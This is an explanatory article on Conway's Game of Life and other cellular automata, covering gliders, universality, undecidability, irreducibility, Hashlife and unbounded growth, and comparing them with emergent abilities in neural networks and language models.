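# The Game of Life and emergent capabilities in neural networks: what simple local rules show about prediction and interpretation

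## What are the Game of Life and a neural network, and why compare them?

The Game of Life, or Life, is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which the same rule sets every cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. The mathematician John Conway devised it at the University of Cambridge, and it became famous after *The fantastic combinations of John Conway's new solitaire game "life"* (Gardner, 1970) presented it to the readers of *Scientific American*. Someone lays out a starting pattern and the rule determines everything after that, so Life is a game only in a loose sense, with no opponents and no moves to choose.

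An artificial neural network is a program built from a very large number of simple arithmetic operations. Its behaviour depends on numbers adjusted during training rather than on step-by-step instructions from a programmer. The large language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, and they can do things nobody wrote a procedure for, such as translating or writing computer code. Life is a common illustration of how this might be possible. The machine-learning paper *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses Life and its one-dimensional relatives as small worked examples of emergence, meaning large-scale behaviour that is hard to see in the small-scale rules.

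### Conway's rule

Life's grid is an endless sheet of squares. A cell is either alive or dead, and it has eight neighbours, the four beside it and the four at its corners. All cells change together, once per step:

- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes alive.
- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

The rule is usually written B3/S23, which means that a cell is born if it has exactly three live neighbors and survives if it has two or three. The rule is deterministic, so a given starting pattern always develops in the same way.

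According to Gardner, Conway experimented for a long time to find a rule that met three requirements. No starting pattern should have a simple proof that it grows for ever, some patterns should apparently do so, and some simple starts should keep changing for a long time before they die out, freeze or fall into a repeating cycle. Gardner sums up the aim as making the population's behaviour unpredictable. The physicists Cornu and Hilhorst (2018), in *Density decay and growth of correlations in the Game of Life*, explain that under many rules of this type a small patch of live cells typically spreads until it fills the whole grid, and that Conway wanted to come as close to those rules as he could without choosing one of them. Because Conway picked the rule for how it behaves, Life's behaviour is weak evidence about what simple rules do in general.

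### A glider, step by step

The best-known pattern in Life is the glider, which has five live cells. Below, `#` marks a live cell and `.` a dead one, and all cells outside the picture are dead.

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
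. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

To get from step 0 to step 1, count the live neighbours of each cell and apply the rule. Five cells are enough to show how it goes, with rows numbered from the top and columns from the left:

| Cell | At step 0 | Live neighbours | At step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 2 | alive | 1 | dead |
| Row 2, column 3 | alive | 3 | alive |
| Row 2, column 1 | dead | 3 | alive |
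| Row 2, column 2 | dead | 5 | dead |
| Row 4, column 2 | dead | 3 | alive |

At step 2 the shape is a mirror image of the original, flipped about a diagonal and one row lower. By step 4 it has flipped back to the original shape, one row below and one column to the right of where it started, and the cycle repeats. The glider therefore travels at a quarter of what Conway called the speed of light, which is one cell per step, the fastest any influence can spread in Life.

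No cell in the picture is alive in all five frames. The pattern moves as some cells come alive and others die, although the B3/S23 rule has no term for movement.

Life enthusiasts sort patterns by what they do over time. A still life never changes. The most common is the block, a two-by-two square. An oscillator returns to its starting state after a fixed number of steps, called its period. The simplest is the blinker, a row of three cells that alternates between horizontal and vertical. A spaceship, such as the glider, also returns to its starting shape, but in a different place. *Searching for Spaceships* (Eppstein, 2002) defines a gun as an oscillator that sends out a moving trail of other patterns. Bill Gosper found the first gun, which releases a glider every 30 steps and was the first known pattern to grow without limit. Enthusiasts didn't find oscillators with the last two missing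 periods, 19 and 41, until 2023. Using these, *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic* (Brown, Karpovich and colleagues, 2023) proves that oscillators of every period exist.

### What most starts turn into

A small change to a starting pattern can completely change what it becomes. Gardner lists what Conway found for single straight rows of live cells. A row of five ends as four blinkers, a row of six dies out, and a row of seven leaves four beehives, which are unchanging six-cell patterns. A row of ten becomes an oscillator that repeats every 15 steps, while rows of 14 and 15 vanish. The list has no obvious pattern that would help predict the next entry. Conway had by then followed one five-cell start, the R-pentomino, for 460 steps, and it was still active.

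Large random starts end up much more alike. Cornu and Hilhorst filled grids of up to 512 by 512 cells at random, with 30 per cent of the cells alive. They joined opposite edges, so that a pattern leaving on one side came back on the other. The activity died down, sometimes only after thousands of steps, until about 2.87 per cent of the cells were alive and everything either stood still or repeated. The great majority of the remaining objects belonged to about a dozen types, two to five cells across, and nearly all the oscillators repeated every two steps. Enthusiasts call this debris ash. On an open grid, a few gliders usually escape.

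Rarer objects appear in ash if one runs enough starts. Eppstein (2009), in *Growth and Decay in Life-Like Cellular Automata*, cites counts by Achim Flammenkamp in which the pulsar, a period-3 oscillator, appeared once in 20,000 objects, and a period-8 oscillator once in 33 million. By March 2025, Adam P. Goucher's census, Catagolue, had run 319 trillion random starts of 16 by 16 cells, which left about seven quadrillion objects of 542,283 types.

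People have built patterns far larger than anything in such a census. The Caterpillar, a spaceship that David Bell, Gabriel Nivasch and Jason Summers constructed in 2004, has about 12 million live cells. Other engineered patterns work as computers, so Life can in principle carry out any computation. All of these patterns would occur infinitely often on an infinite random grid, but Eppstein calculates that the chance of finding a particular pattern in a square a million cells on a side at any given spot is one in 2 to the power of a trillion. Most random starts end in ash, and the elaborate machinery comes almost entirely from starts that somebody designed, so a claim about what Life does is ambiguous unless it specifies the kind of start.

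### Life's relatives

A Life-like rule uses the same grid and the same eight neighbours as Life, and a cell's birth or survival depends only on how many of those neighbours are alive. That number runs from 0 to 8, so a rule consists of nine yes-or-no settings for birth and nine for survival, which gives 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible rules. Eppstein shows that we can tell a good deal about a rule just by reading its settings. If one live neighbour is enough for a birth, even a single live cell grows for ever. If a birth needs four or more, no finite pattern spreads beyond the rectangle that encloses it. The uncertain cases are rules like Conway's, with births on three neighbours but not on fewer. There are 16,384 of these, and searches had found spaceships, which are moving patterns like Life's glider, in 10,736 of them. Such patterns are therefore common among rules similar to Life, even though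 Conway chose his own rule so carefully.

Elementary cellular automata are simpler, with a single row of two-state cells. Each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of the cells on either side. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255. A rule's number is its outputs for the combinations 111, 110, 101, 100, 011, 010, 001 and 000, in that order, read as a binary number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* gives the example of the rule that turns a cell on if exactly one of its two neighbours is on. Its outputs are 01011010, which is 90 in binary, so this is Rule 90.

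In *Four Classes of Behavior*, Wolfram sorts automata by how they behave from random starting states. In class 1, almost every start reaches the same uniform state. Class 2 rules leave simple structures that stay fixed or repeat every few steps, and class 3 rules produce behaviour that looks random in many respects. In class 4, order and randomness mix, and localised structures move about and interact in complicated ways. Wolfram first defined the classes by eye, from thousands of pictures. Life conventionally counts as class 4, but Eppstein suspects that this is mainly because Life was the model for the class. Nobody has proved whether every cell of a random Life grid eventually settles into a repeating cycle. If every cell does, class 2 would be the better label. Wolfram also reported finding hardly any class 4 rules on two-dimensional grids apart from close variants of Life. Eppstein's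 survey of gliders, summarised in *Which "Life"-Like Systems Have Gliders?*, is evidence against this claim.

### Neural networks and language models

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. It does so in layers, each consisting of many small units. A unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a number called a weight, and adds up the products. It then puts the total through a simple fixed function, for instance one that replaces any negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation, which serves as an input to the next layer. In symbols, with inputs *x*, weights *w*, one extra adjustable number *b* and the fixed function *f*:

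activation = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

Suppose a unit has inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −4, and *b* = 0. The total is 6 − 4 = 2, and the activation is 2. If the second weight is −7 instead, the total is −1, so the activation is 0. A single unit does nothing harder than this, but a large language model can have billions or trillions of weights, and nobody knows how to choose good values for them in advance.

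Training finds the values instead. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, developers begin with random weights and a simple task, which is to predict the next word of a snippet of text. After each attempt an algorithm shifts the weights slightly, in a direction that makes the correct answer a little more likely. The usual method is gradient descent. For every weight, it calculates how steeply the error would rise if that weight increased by a tiny amount. This slope can be positive or negative, and the full set of slopes is the gradient. Each weight then moves a small distance downhill:

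new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

The model repeats this trillions of times. Developers usually then train it further, for example towards answers that people rate highly, again by making small changes to the weights.

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To produce a reply, a program picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The network's weights stay fixed. A model writing a reply is a little like Life in that both apply a fixed procedure repeatedly to its own results. One difference is that Conway chose Life's rule by hand, and it takes only a few sentences to state.

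### The comparison

The idea that simple units might together have abilities that none has alone predates language models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, draws on the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that the behavior of a large aggregate of particles is not a simple extrapolation from the behavior of a few, and on John Hopfield, who studied networks of very simple neurons. In 1982, Hopfield asked whether the ability to compute might be partly a spontaneous collective result of many such neurons interacting, a question that *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) takes up.

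Conway's rule contains no term for a glider, a gun or a computer, yet all three exist under it. Similarly, a trained network can translate French and play chess, though its arithmetic has no term for either. In both cases, someone can know exactly what each part does and still be surprised by the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a phrase for this, "macro-surprises despite complete micro-knowledge".

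Writers often call the interacting parts of such systems agents. In Life, an agent is a cell or a pattern that persists, such as a glider, and the word implies no goals. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), which treats small language models as the cells of a larger system, argues that any ability of a Life pattern is trivially emergent because a Life cell has no competence of its own. When the parts are already capable, as language models are, researchers have to show that an ability belongs to the group. A single unit in a neural network only multiplies, adds and applies a fixed function, so it is much closer to a Life cell than to a language model.

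The comparison bundles together several claims that can come apart, since each might hold for Life and fail for networks, or the reverse:

- The behaviour is unbounded: new things keep appearing, without a final limit.
- It is unpredictable: there is no way to find out what the system will do that is much shorter than running it.
- It is emergent: the whole has abilities that are missing from its parts, or from smaller systems of the same kind.
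- It is interpretable: someone who can read the rule, or the weights, can get from there to an explanation of what the system does. Life's rule fits on one line. Researchers can also read out every weight of a language model and record every activation, but, as Quanta Magazine puts it, "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation".

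## Why can no general method foretell a Life pattern's fate?

Mathematicians have proved that no computer program can correctly determine, for every finite Life pattern, whether it will ever die out or whether a chosen cell will ever come alive. The proof depends on the fact that Life patterns can work as computers. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell in every case whether another program will eventually stop, and his result also applies to computers built in Life.

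### Gliders as signals

Gosper's gun emits a glider every 30 steps. If we divide time into slots of 30 steps, a slot with a glider can stand for 1 and a slot without one for 0, so a stream of gliders carries a string of bits. An undisturbed gun produces all 1s, and empty space is read as all 0s.

Two gliders that meet at right angles with the right timing destroy each other and leave nothing behind. Suppose that stream *a* crosses stream *b* in this way. A glider in *a* gets through only if the matching slot in *b* is empty, so what remains of *a* is "*a* and not *b*". As Myreen and Carneiro (2025) explain in *GOL in GOL in HOL*, this kind of collision is enough to build logic gates:

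- To get "not *a*", cross a full stream of gliders with *a*. The gliders that survive are the ones that met a gap.
- To get "*a* and *b*", first make "not *b*", then cross *a* with it. A glider in *a* now survives only where *b* had a glider too.
- To get "*a* or *b*", send a full stream across both *a* and *b*. What survives is "neither *a* nor *b*", and a second full stream reverses that.

The second of these, the AND gate, gives these results:

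| *a* | *b* | "not *b*" | What remains of *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Gliders travel in straight lines through empty space, so a signal made of them needs no wire, but there must be ways to turn it, copy it and let it cross other signals. Rendell (2014) lists Conway's solutions in *Turing Machine Universality of the Game of Life*. For example, two streams with a glider every 30 steps can't cross without collisions, but they can if each has a glider every 60 steps. Conway thinned his streams with a collision in which one glider knocks another back the way it came. Small still lifes called eaters absorb unwanted gliders and then recover their shape.

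### A block as a memory

A computer built from gates alone has a fixed amount of memory, but Turing's result is about machines with unlimited memory. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer with an endless tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol. A head reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules determines what it writes there, which way it moves and when it stops. As far as anyone knows, a Turing machine can do any calculation that a person or computer can do by following a fixed procedure.

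Conway replaced the endless tape with a single two-by-two block. The block's distance from a fixed point represents a number, which can be as large as we like because the grid is infinite. Groups of gliders push the block away to increase the number and pull it back to reduce it. According to the website *Conway's Game of Life*, Conway needed 30 gliders to push the block three diagonal spaces and two to pull it back. Dean Hickerson later found a way to push it one space with three gliders and pull it one space with two. The machine must also detect when the number is zero. In Hickerson's design, an extra glider crosses the pattern during each subtraction and disappears if the block has reached zero.

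A memory of this kind is a counter. A counter machine can only add one to a counter, subtract one unless the counter is at zero, and choose its next instruction based on whether it could subtract. To add counter A to counter B, it subtracts one from A, adds one to B, and repeats until A is at zero.

These operations are enough to imitate a Turing machine. Suppose the tape holds only 0s and 1s and looks like this, with brackets around the square under the head:

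```
1 0 1 [1] 0 1 1
```

The part to the left of the head, read as a binary number, is 101, or 5. The part to the right, read from the far end, is 110, or 6. Two counters can hold these numbers. If the head writes 0 and moves right, the left part becomes 1010, or 10, which is twice 5 plus the 0 just written. The right part becomes 11, or 3, which is half of 6, and the remainder, 0, is the symbol now under the head. Every move of the head therefore doubles one number and halves the other, and a counter machine can do both by repeatedly adding and subtracting one, with the help of a few spare counters.

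Conway's construction, published in 1982 in *Winning Ways for your Mathematical Plays*, which he wrote with Elwyn Berlekamp and Richard Guy, shows that Life is universal, meaning that a suitable starting pattern can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Gosper independently outlined a proof, according to MathWorld. The book described the parts of a computer but did not assemble a complete machine. Conway and his coauthors wrote that once the gates and wires existed, building a computer was "just an engineering problem", as quoted in *Selecting Continuous Life-Like Cellular Automata for Halting Unpredictability* (2022).

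### Computers that people have built in Life

Paul Rendell built a working Turing machine in Life in 2000. It had a short tape and could double the length of a string of symbols. In 2002 Paul Chapman used Hickerson's sliding blocks to build a universal counter machine, which can imitate any other counter machine. Chapman's machine had 12 counters, 87 instructions and about 240,000 live cells at the start. Rendell reports that it took just over 32.5 million steps to calculate 1 + 1.

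Counters are slow because the numbers in them become enormous. LifeWiki's *Universal computer* points out that a counter machine needs exponentially more space than a machine that stores its data on a tape. Rendell therefore enlarged his Turing machine into a universal one in 2010. A finite pattern can't contain an infinite tape, so he added a way for the tape to grow. *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life* describes two groups of moving patterns, one on each side of the tape, which send out gliders as they travel. The gliders collide to form new tape faster than the machine can use it up.

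Myreen and Carneiro have since used a computer to check every step of a proof about such a machine. Their pattern is a square of 3,150 by 3,150 cells that simulates one Life cell. Copies laid side by side exchange their states through streams of spaceships, count their live neighbours and then all update together, so the grid of copies runs its own game of Life.

### How the halting problem becomes a question about Life

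The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop when it runs on a given input. Suppose a program H always answers this correctly. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it ran on its own text. If H's answer is yes, D runs for ever, and if the answer is no, D stops. When D runs on its own text, it therefore stops if H's answer is that it doesn't, and runs for ever if H's answer is that it stops. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

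Conway's construction lets us turn this into a result about Life:

1. Take any program and its input. A fixed procedure translates them into instructions for a counter machine, and then into a finite Life pattern.
2. Connect the machine's "stop" instruction to an output that releases one glider along a diagonal which nothing else crosses. Choose a cell on that diagonal, far from the machine.
3. If the program stops, the glider reaches the chosen cell and brings it to life. If the program never stops, the cell stays dead for ever.
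4. Suppose there were a method that could decide, for any finite pattern and any cell, whether that cell will ever be alive. We could use it on the pattern from step 2 and learn whether the program stops. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there is no such method.

Mathematicians call a class of yes-or-no questions undecidable if no single algorithm answers all of them correctly. Whether a Life pattern eventually dies out is undecidable in this sense. *Winning Ways* proposed a computer, built as a Life pattern, that would destroy itself when it finished and leave the grid empty. Any method for deciding whether patterns die out would therefore also decide whether computations finish, which is the halting problem and is known to be undecidable.

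### What the result does and doesn't cover

The result covers all finite patterns on an infinite grid over unlimited time. To find out whether a cell will be alive at any point in the next million steps, we can run the pattern for a million steps and look. Even without a time limit, if the cell ever comes alive, running the pattern long enough will show it. But as long as the cell stays dead, running the pattern can't generally tell us whether it will stay dead forever.

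Wolfram Science illustrates this with four starting patterns for a one-dimensional automaton whose cells have four colours. One dies out after 36 steps and another after 1,017. The fate of the other two is still unclear after a million steps.

Undecidability also doesn't make any particular pattern's fate unknowable. A blinker will obviously go on blinking. A harder case is a pattern that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. The pattern tries every combination in turn and releases a glider if it finds one that works. For centuries nobody could have said whether the glider would ever appear, but Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, so we now know that it won't. His proof settles this one problem, which is consistent with Turing's result that no single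 method works for every problem.

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply a related limit on proof. For any consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and can be listed mechanically, someone could design a Life pattern that never releases a glider, even though the axioms can't prove that it never does. Stronger axioms may settle that pattern's fate, but they'll leave the fates of other patterns unsettled.

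According to *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?* (2022), every known way to run unlimited computations in Life requires the rest of the grid to be empty, or at least not to interfere. The proof therefore gives little reason to think that the fate of a typical random start is hard to work out.

### Why a finite grid is different

Suppose Life runs on a square of *n* by *n* cells whose opposite edges are joined. Each cell has two possible states, so the whole grid has 2 to the power of *n*² possible states. Since the rule is deterministic, once the grid returns to an earlier state it repeats the same cycle forever. It must return to one within that many steps, because by then it has run out of new states. A program can therefore settle any question about whether something will ever happen on this grid by running the pattern until a state repeats.

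A 10-by-10 grid has 100 cells and 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer running a billion steps per second would need about 40 trillion years to go through that many, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. The program could detect a cycle without storing all those states by running two copies of the pattern, one twice as fast as the other, and stopping when they match. They can match only once the pattern has entered a cycle. Actual patterns usually settle much sooner, as Cornu and Hilhorst's far larger random grids did.

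No known method quickly predicts the fate of every pattern. According to the survey *Playing Games with Algorithms*, deciding whether a Life population dies out within a limited region is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists expect that such problems have no fast general solution. A computer can therefore always determine a pattern's fate on a finite grid, but it may take far too long to be practical.

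### Four reasons why prediction can fail

People often call Life unpredictable without saying which of several obstacles they mean. Four of them are easy to confuse:

| Obstacle | What it means | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidability | No single algorithm answers the question for every pattern | A limit on the time or on the size of the grid |
| Computational irreducibility | No method is much shorter than running the process | Nothing, but enough computing time gives the answer |
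| Sensitivity to small changes | One changed cell can alter much of the later pattern | An exact record of the start |
| Ignorance of the start | Nobody has seen the whole starting pattern | Observation |

Life is deterministic, so the only facts a forecaster can be missing are those about the starting pattern. Even with the state of every cell known, no general method can determine every pattern's fate, because the problem is undecidable.

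A system can be very sensitive to its starting state and still be easy to predict. To measure sensitivity, researchers run an automaton twice, from starts that differ in one cell, and record how the difference spreads. The review *Predictability* describes this technique as damage spreading. In Rule 90, a cell is on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. Changing one starting cell changes 1,024 cells after 1,023 steps. Yet after 1,024 steps, a cell is on if exactly one of the two starting cells 1,024 places to its left and right was on. Similar shortcuts exist for every other number of steps, so we can predict what Rule 90 will do without running it.

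Undecidability also differs from irreducibility. It concerns what happens over unlimited time, whereas irreducibility is about how much computation it takes to find the state after a given number of steps, such as a million. *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* (2021) shows, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that some automata can carry out any computation but only very inefficiently. Their long-run fate is undecidable even though predicting a fixed number of steps is comparatively easy. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, a study of simpler large-scale descriptions of automata, nevertheless uses the two terms interchangeably for lack of a better definition of irreducibility.

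### Wolfram's claim about shortcuts

An astronomer can use a formula to find where an idealised planet will be in a thousand years without working out its position on every day before that. Wolfram (1985) argues in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* that many systems allow no such shortcut, and calls them computationally irreducible. He reasons that predicting a system faster than it runs takes a computation more sophisticated than the system's own. If the system is itself a universal computer, no computer is more sophisticated, so we have to follow it step by step.

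Wolfram also expected most of his class 3 automata, whose behaviour looks random, to be irreducible, even those that might not be universal. In *A New Kind of Science* he argues more broadly that irreducibility should be common in nature. He bases this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple is universal, even when it starts from a typical simple state. The principle is a conjecture, which Wolfram supports with many examples.

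The best-known example is Rule 110, an elementary automaton whose eight outputs are 01101110. Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that it is universal. He showed that Rule 110 can imitate a cyclic tag system, a very simple kind of computer that works on a string of 0s and 1s. It has a fixed list of shorter strings, which it goes through in order and then starts again. At each step it removes the first digit of the main string. If that digit was 1, it adds the current string from the list to the end, and if the digit was 0, it adds nothing. *Computability and Tiling Problems* (2023) gives an example with the list 101, 110, 10 and the starting string 11. The first few steps go like this:

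| Current string | First digit | List entry | Next string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 101 | 1101 |
| 1101 | 1 | 110 | 101110 |
| 101110 | 1 | 10 | 0111010 |
| 0111010 | 0 | 101 | 111010 |

With the right list and starting string, such a system can carry out any computation. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) explains that in Cook's construction, groups of Rule 110's moving structures stand for the digits and list entries. The computation takes place as these groups collide.

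Rule 110 depends more on its starting state than Life does. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) notes that machines based on Rule 110 need a fixed repeating pattern on both sides of the input and have no built-in way to stop. Cook's proof is still strong evidence that universality doesn't need complicated rules, but it is weaker evidence for the part of Wolfram's principle about typical starting states, because Cook had to design his starting states with great care.

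### What is proved about shortcuts

Wolfram's argument from universality can rule out a shortcut that works for every starting pattern, but it doesn't show that every pattern's fate is hard to predict. A universal computer can also run programs whose results are easy to foresee. For example, Chapman's machine took 32.5 million steps to add 1 and 1, but anyone could have given the answer in advance.

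Some cellular automata can be predicted with far less work than running every step. In Rule 90, the work needed to find a cell's state depends mainly on how many digits the number of steps has. Wolfram gives similar examples in which 20 steps of another automaton give the outcome of a million steps, because 1,000,000 has 20 digits in binary. Mathematicians have proved that no method can save this much work for every Life pattern. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which says that computers can solve more problems when they have much more time, and from the fact that Life can run a Turing machine without slowing it down too much.

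Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, as *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) reports. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time, and the P-complete problems are the ones in P that seem hardest to divide among many processors. If one of them had a very fast parallel solution, so would every problem in P, according to *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness*. Most researchers doubt that such a solution exists, but nobody has ruled it out. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) therefore claims more than has been proved when it concludes from Rule 110's universality that finding a later state requires running every step "without shortcuts".

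The full claim of irreducibility is stronger than either of these results. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) defined a process as irreducible, roughly, if every way of computing its state at step *n* has to pass through something close to all the earlier states. They proved that no computation of such a process can be faster than simulating it. According to *Explaining Emergence* (2023), nobody had yet rigorously shown that Rule 110 meets this definition.

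### Hashlife

In the early 1980s, Gosper invented Hashlife, an algorithm that runs many Life patterns much faster than step-by-step simulation. It relies on Life's speed limit of one cell per step. Cells outside an 8 by 8 square are at least three cells away from its central 4 by 4 cells, so they can't affect the centre for two steps. The square alone therefore determines what its centre will look like two steps later.

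Hashlife works this out once and stores the answer. Whenever the same 8-by-8 square turns up again, anywhere on the grid and at any time, the program looks up the result. It builds the answers for large squares from those for smaller ones:

1. For a 4-by-4 square, apply Life's rule to find the central 2 by 2 cells one step later.
2. Divide an 8-by-8 square into nine overlapping 4-by-4 squares. Their centres fit together into a 6-by-6 square, one step later.
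3. Divide that into four overlapping 4-by-4 squares. Their centres form the 4-by-4 centre of the original square, two steps later.
4. Use the same procedure for squares of 16 by 16, 32 by 32 and so on.

Doubling the side of the square doubles the number of steps that one lookup can skip. A square 1,024 cells wide gives the state of its centre 256 steps later. In a regular pattern, such as a gun with its trail of evenly spaced gliders, the same large squares occur again and again, so Hashlife can skip more and more steps at a time with little extra computation. The free program Golly uses Hashlife to run some patterns for more than four billion steps. Hashlife also speeds up computers built in Life, because they consist of many copies of the same parts. In *A Fully Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life*, Rendell presents his machine as visible evidence of the algorithm's speed.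 In December 2024, a Life enthusiast designed a 32-bit processor specifically to run well under Hashlife.

Hashlife saves work by reusing stored results, and Wolfram notes that lookup methods help only if some large blocks occur often enough. While a random starting pattern is still changing chaotically, most of its large squares are new, so the program must compute each one and fill its memory with results it may never reuse. Hashlife finds shortcuts for many elaborate patterns, but not for all of them.

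Hashlife can't make the halting problem decidable, however many steps it leaps ahead at once. Each leap ends at a definite step, but there is no last step at which to check whether a chosen cell will ever come alive. A cell that is still dead after four billion steps may come alive on the next one or stay dead forever.

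## Does Life keep producing new things without limit?

Life does keep producing new things in two senses, because some finite patterns grow forever and people can build an endless variety of objects. It is less clear whether it keeps producing new kinds of object from a starting pattern that nobody designed. Random grids of the sizes that researchers can run settle into ash (leftover still and repeating patterns), but nobody knows what would happen on a vastly larger grid.

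### Patterns that grow for ever

Conway at first conjectured that no finite pattern could grow without limit. In *The Game of Life, Part I*, Gardner (1970) announced that Conway would pay $50 to the first person to prove or disprove this before the end of the year. Gosper and his team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won the prize in November with the glider gun.

Wolfram, in *What Can We Learn about Engineering and Innovation from Half a Century*, traces Gosper's gun to the R-pentomino, the five-cell start whose fate Conway had left open. The R-pentomino settles after 1,103 steps, and a pattern called the queen bee appears in its debris at step 785. Brown and colleagues describe how a queen bee turns to face the other way over 15 steps and leaves a beehive behind. Over the next 15 steps it returns to its original position and leaves a second beehive, but then it runs into the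 first beehive and the cycle breaks down. A block in the right place destroys a beehive and survives, so a queen bee with a block at each end shuttles back and forth forever. In Gosper's gun, two queen bees meet every 30 steps, and each meeting produces a glider.

A glider has five cells, so the gun's population rises by five every 30 steps on average. The breeder, which dates from 1971, grows faster. It builds one glider gun after another, and they all keep firing, so its population rises with the square of the number of steps. No pattern can grow at a faster rate in the long run. Because of Life's speed limit, a pattern that starts inside an *n*-by-*n* square still fits inside a square of side *n* + 2*t* after *t* steps, so its population is at most (*n* + 2*t*)².

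A pattern in Life can grow for ever without producing anything new, and such patterns can arise without being designed. The switch engine, which Charles Corderman discovered in 1971, moves diagonally and leaves debris behind it. The debris eventually destroys it unless other objects stabilise it, in which case it lays blocks or releases gliders for ever. According to *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders*, these two stable versions are the most common patterns with unlimited growth to come out of random starts. Even a pattern one cell high can produce them. The website *Conway’s Game of Life* gives the smallest example, a row 39 cells long that Paul Callahan found by exhaustive search in 1998. By step 1,483 it has turned into two block-laying switch engines, and from then on it only adds more blocks. A gun likewise only adds more gliders.

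### What people can build

In the 1950s, John von Neumann set out to prove that a machine could build a copy of itself. Using a cellular automaton with 29 states per cell, he designed a pattern of about 200,000 cells that contained a universal constructor, a machine that builds whatever its instructions describe. The pattern could therefore reproduce when its instructions described itself. Copying alone is much easier. Gardner gives a rule by Edward Fredkin in which a cell is alive at the next step if an odd number of its four side neighbours are alive now. Under this rule, every finite pattern eventually turns into four copies of itself. The ability to build many different things is therefore a stronger sign of what a rule allows than the ability to copy.

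Life has universal constructors too. They work by firing gliders and can make any object that colliding gliders can make. Early arguments showed that such patterns must exist, and enthusiasts later built them. In 2013 Dave Greene completed a Life pattern that copies itself in full, including its instructions. In 2018 Adam P. Goucher finished the 0E0P metacell, a huge pattern that imitates a single cell and can build copies of itself in the surrounding empty space.

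The same early arguments had a consequence for oscillators. A universal constructor can in principle serve as a reflector, an object that turns a glider through a right angle and then restores itself. Gliders can circulate round a loop of reflectors, and a longer loop gives a longer period. Brown and colleagues explain that enthusiasts therefore knew from the earliest days that at most a finite number of periods could be missing. In 2013 Mike Playle found a small reflector, the Snark, which makes the construction simple:

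1. Place four Snarks at the corners of a tilted rectangle whose sides are *n* and *m* diagonal cells long, so that a glider travels round and round.
2. A glider takes four steps to cross each diagonal cell, and each Snark delays it by two steps. One lap therefore takes 4(2*n* + 2*m*) + 8 steps, which equals 8(*n* + *m* + 1).
3. Put eight equally spaced gliders on the loop. The whole pattern repeats as soon as each glider reaches the place where the next one started, which takes *n* + *m* + 1 steps.

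For a period of 100, the sides can be 49 and 50. A Snark needs 43 steps to recover between gliders, so the method works for every period from 43 upwards. People had to find oscillators with shorter periods individually. The proof that every period exists guarantees infinitely many different oscillators, but nearly all of them can be the same machine with longer sides.

### Fifteen gliders

According to a 2022 result, 15 gliders can build anything that any number of gliders can build, if they start in the right places. Fifteen gliders have only 75 live cells between them, and there are infinitely many objects they can build, so the design of the object must be in the distances between the gliders, which can be as large as we like.

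The gliders first collide in three groups and produce four switch engines, one of which approaches the others from very far away. A signal travels back and forth across the gap, and each round trip takes about half as long as the one before. The signal comes back as either a glider or a missing glider, depending on whether the remaining distance, in suitable units, is odd or even. This converts the distance into a string of bits. In a simplified version, a distance of 13 is odd, which gives a 1 and leaves 6 after halving and rounding down. The 6 is even, which gives a 0 and leaves 3. The 3 is odd, which gives a 1 and leaves 1, and that gives the final 1, so the string is 1011.

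The bits serve as instructions for a universal constructor, which has to build the chosen object and then remove all the debris, including itself. Enthusiasts had worked on the idea since 2015 and built prototypes by 2018, according to *Current RCT Technology, Part 1* (2022). Pavel Grankovskiy finished a complete 16-glider recipe in November 2022, and he and another enthusiast, known as dani, then reduced the number to 15. Their test object was a pattern that displays decimal numbers. Its recipe has 1,665,791 bits, of which only 58,173 are used to build the object. Most of the rest are used to build a more efficient construction arm, and about 134,000 are used for cleaning up.

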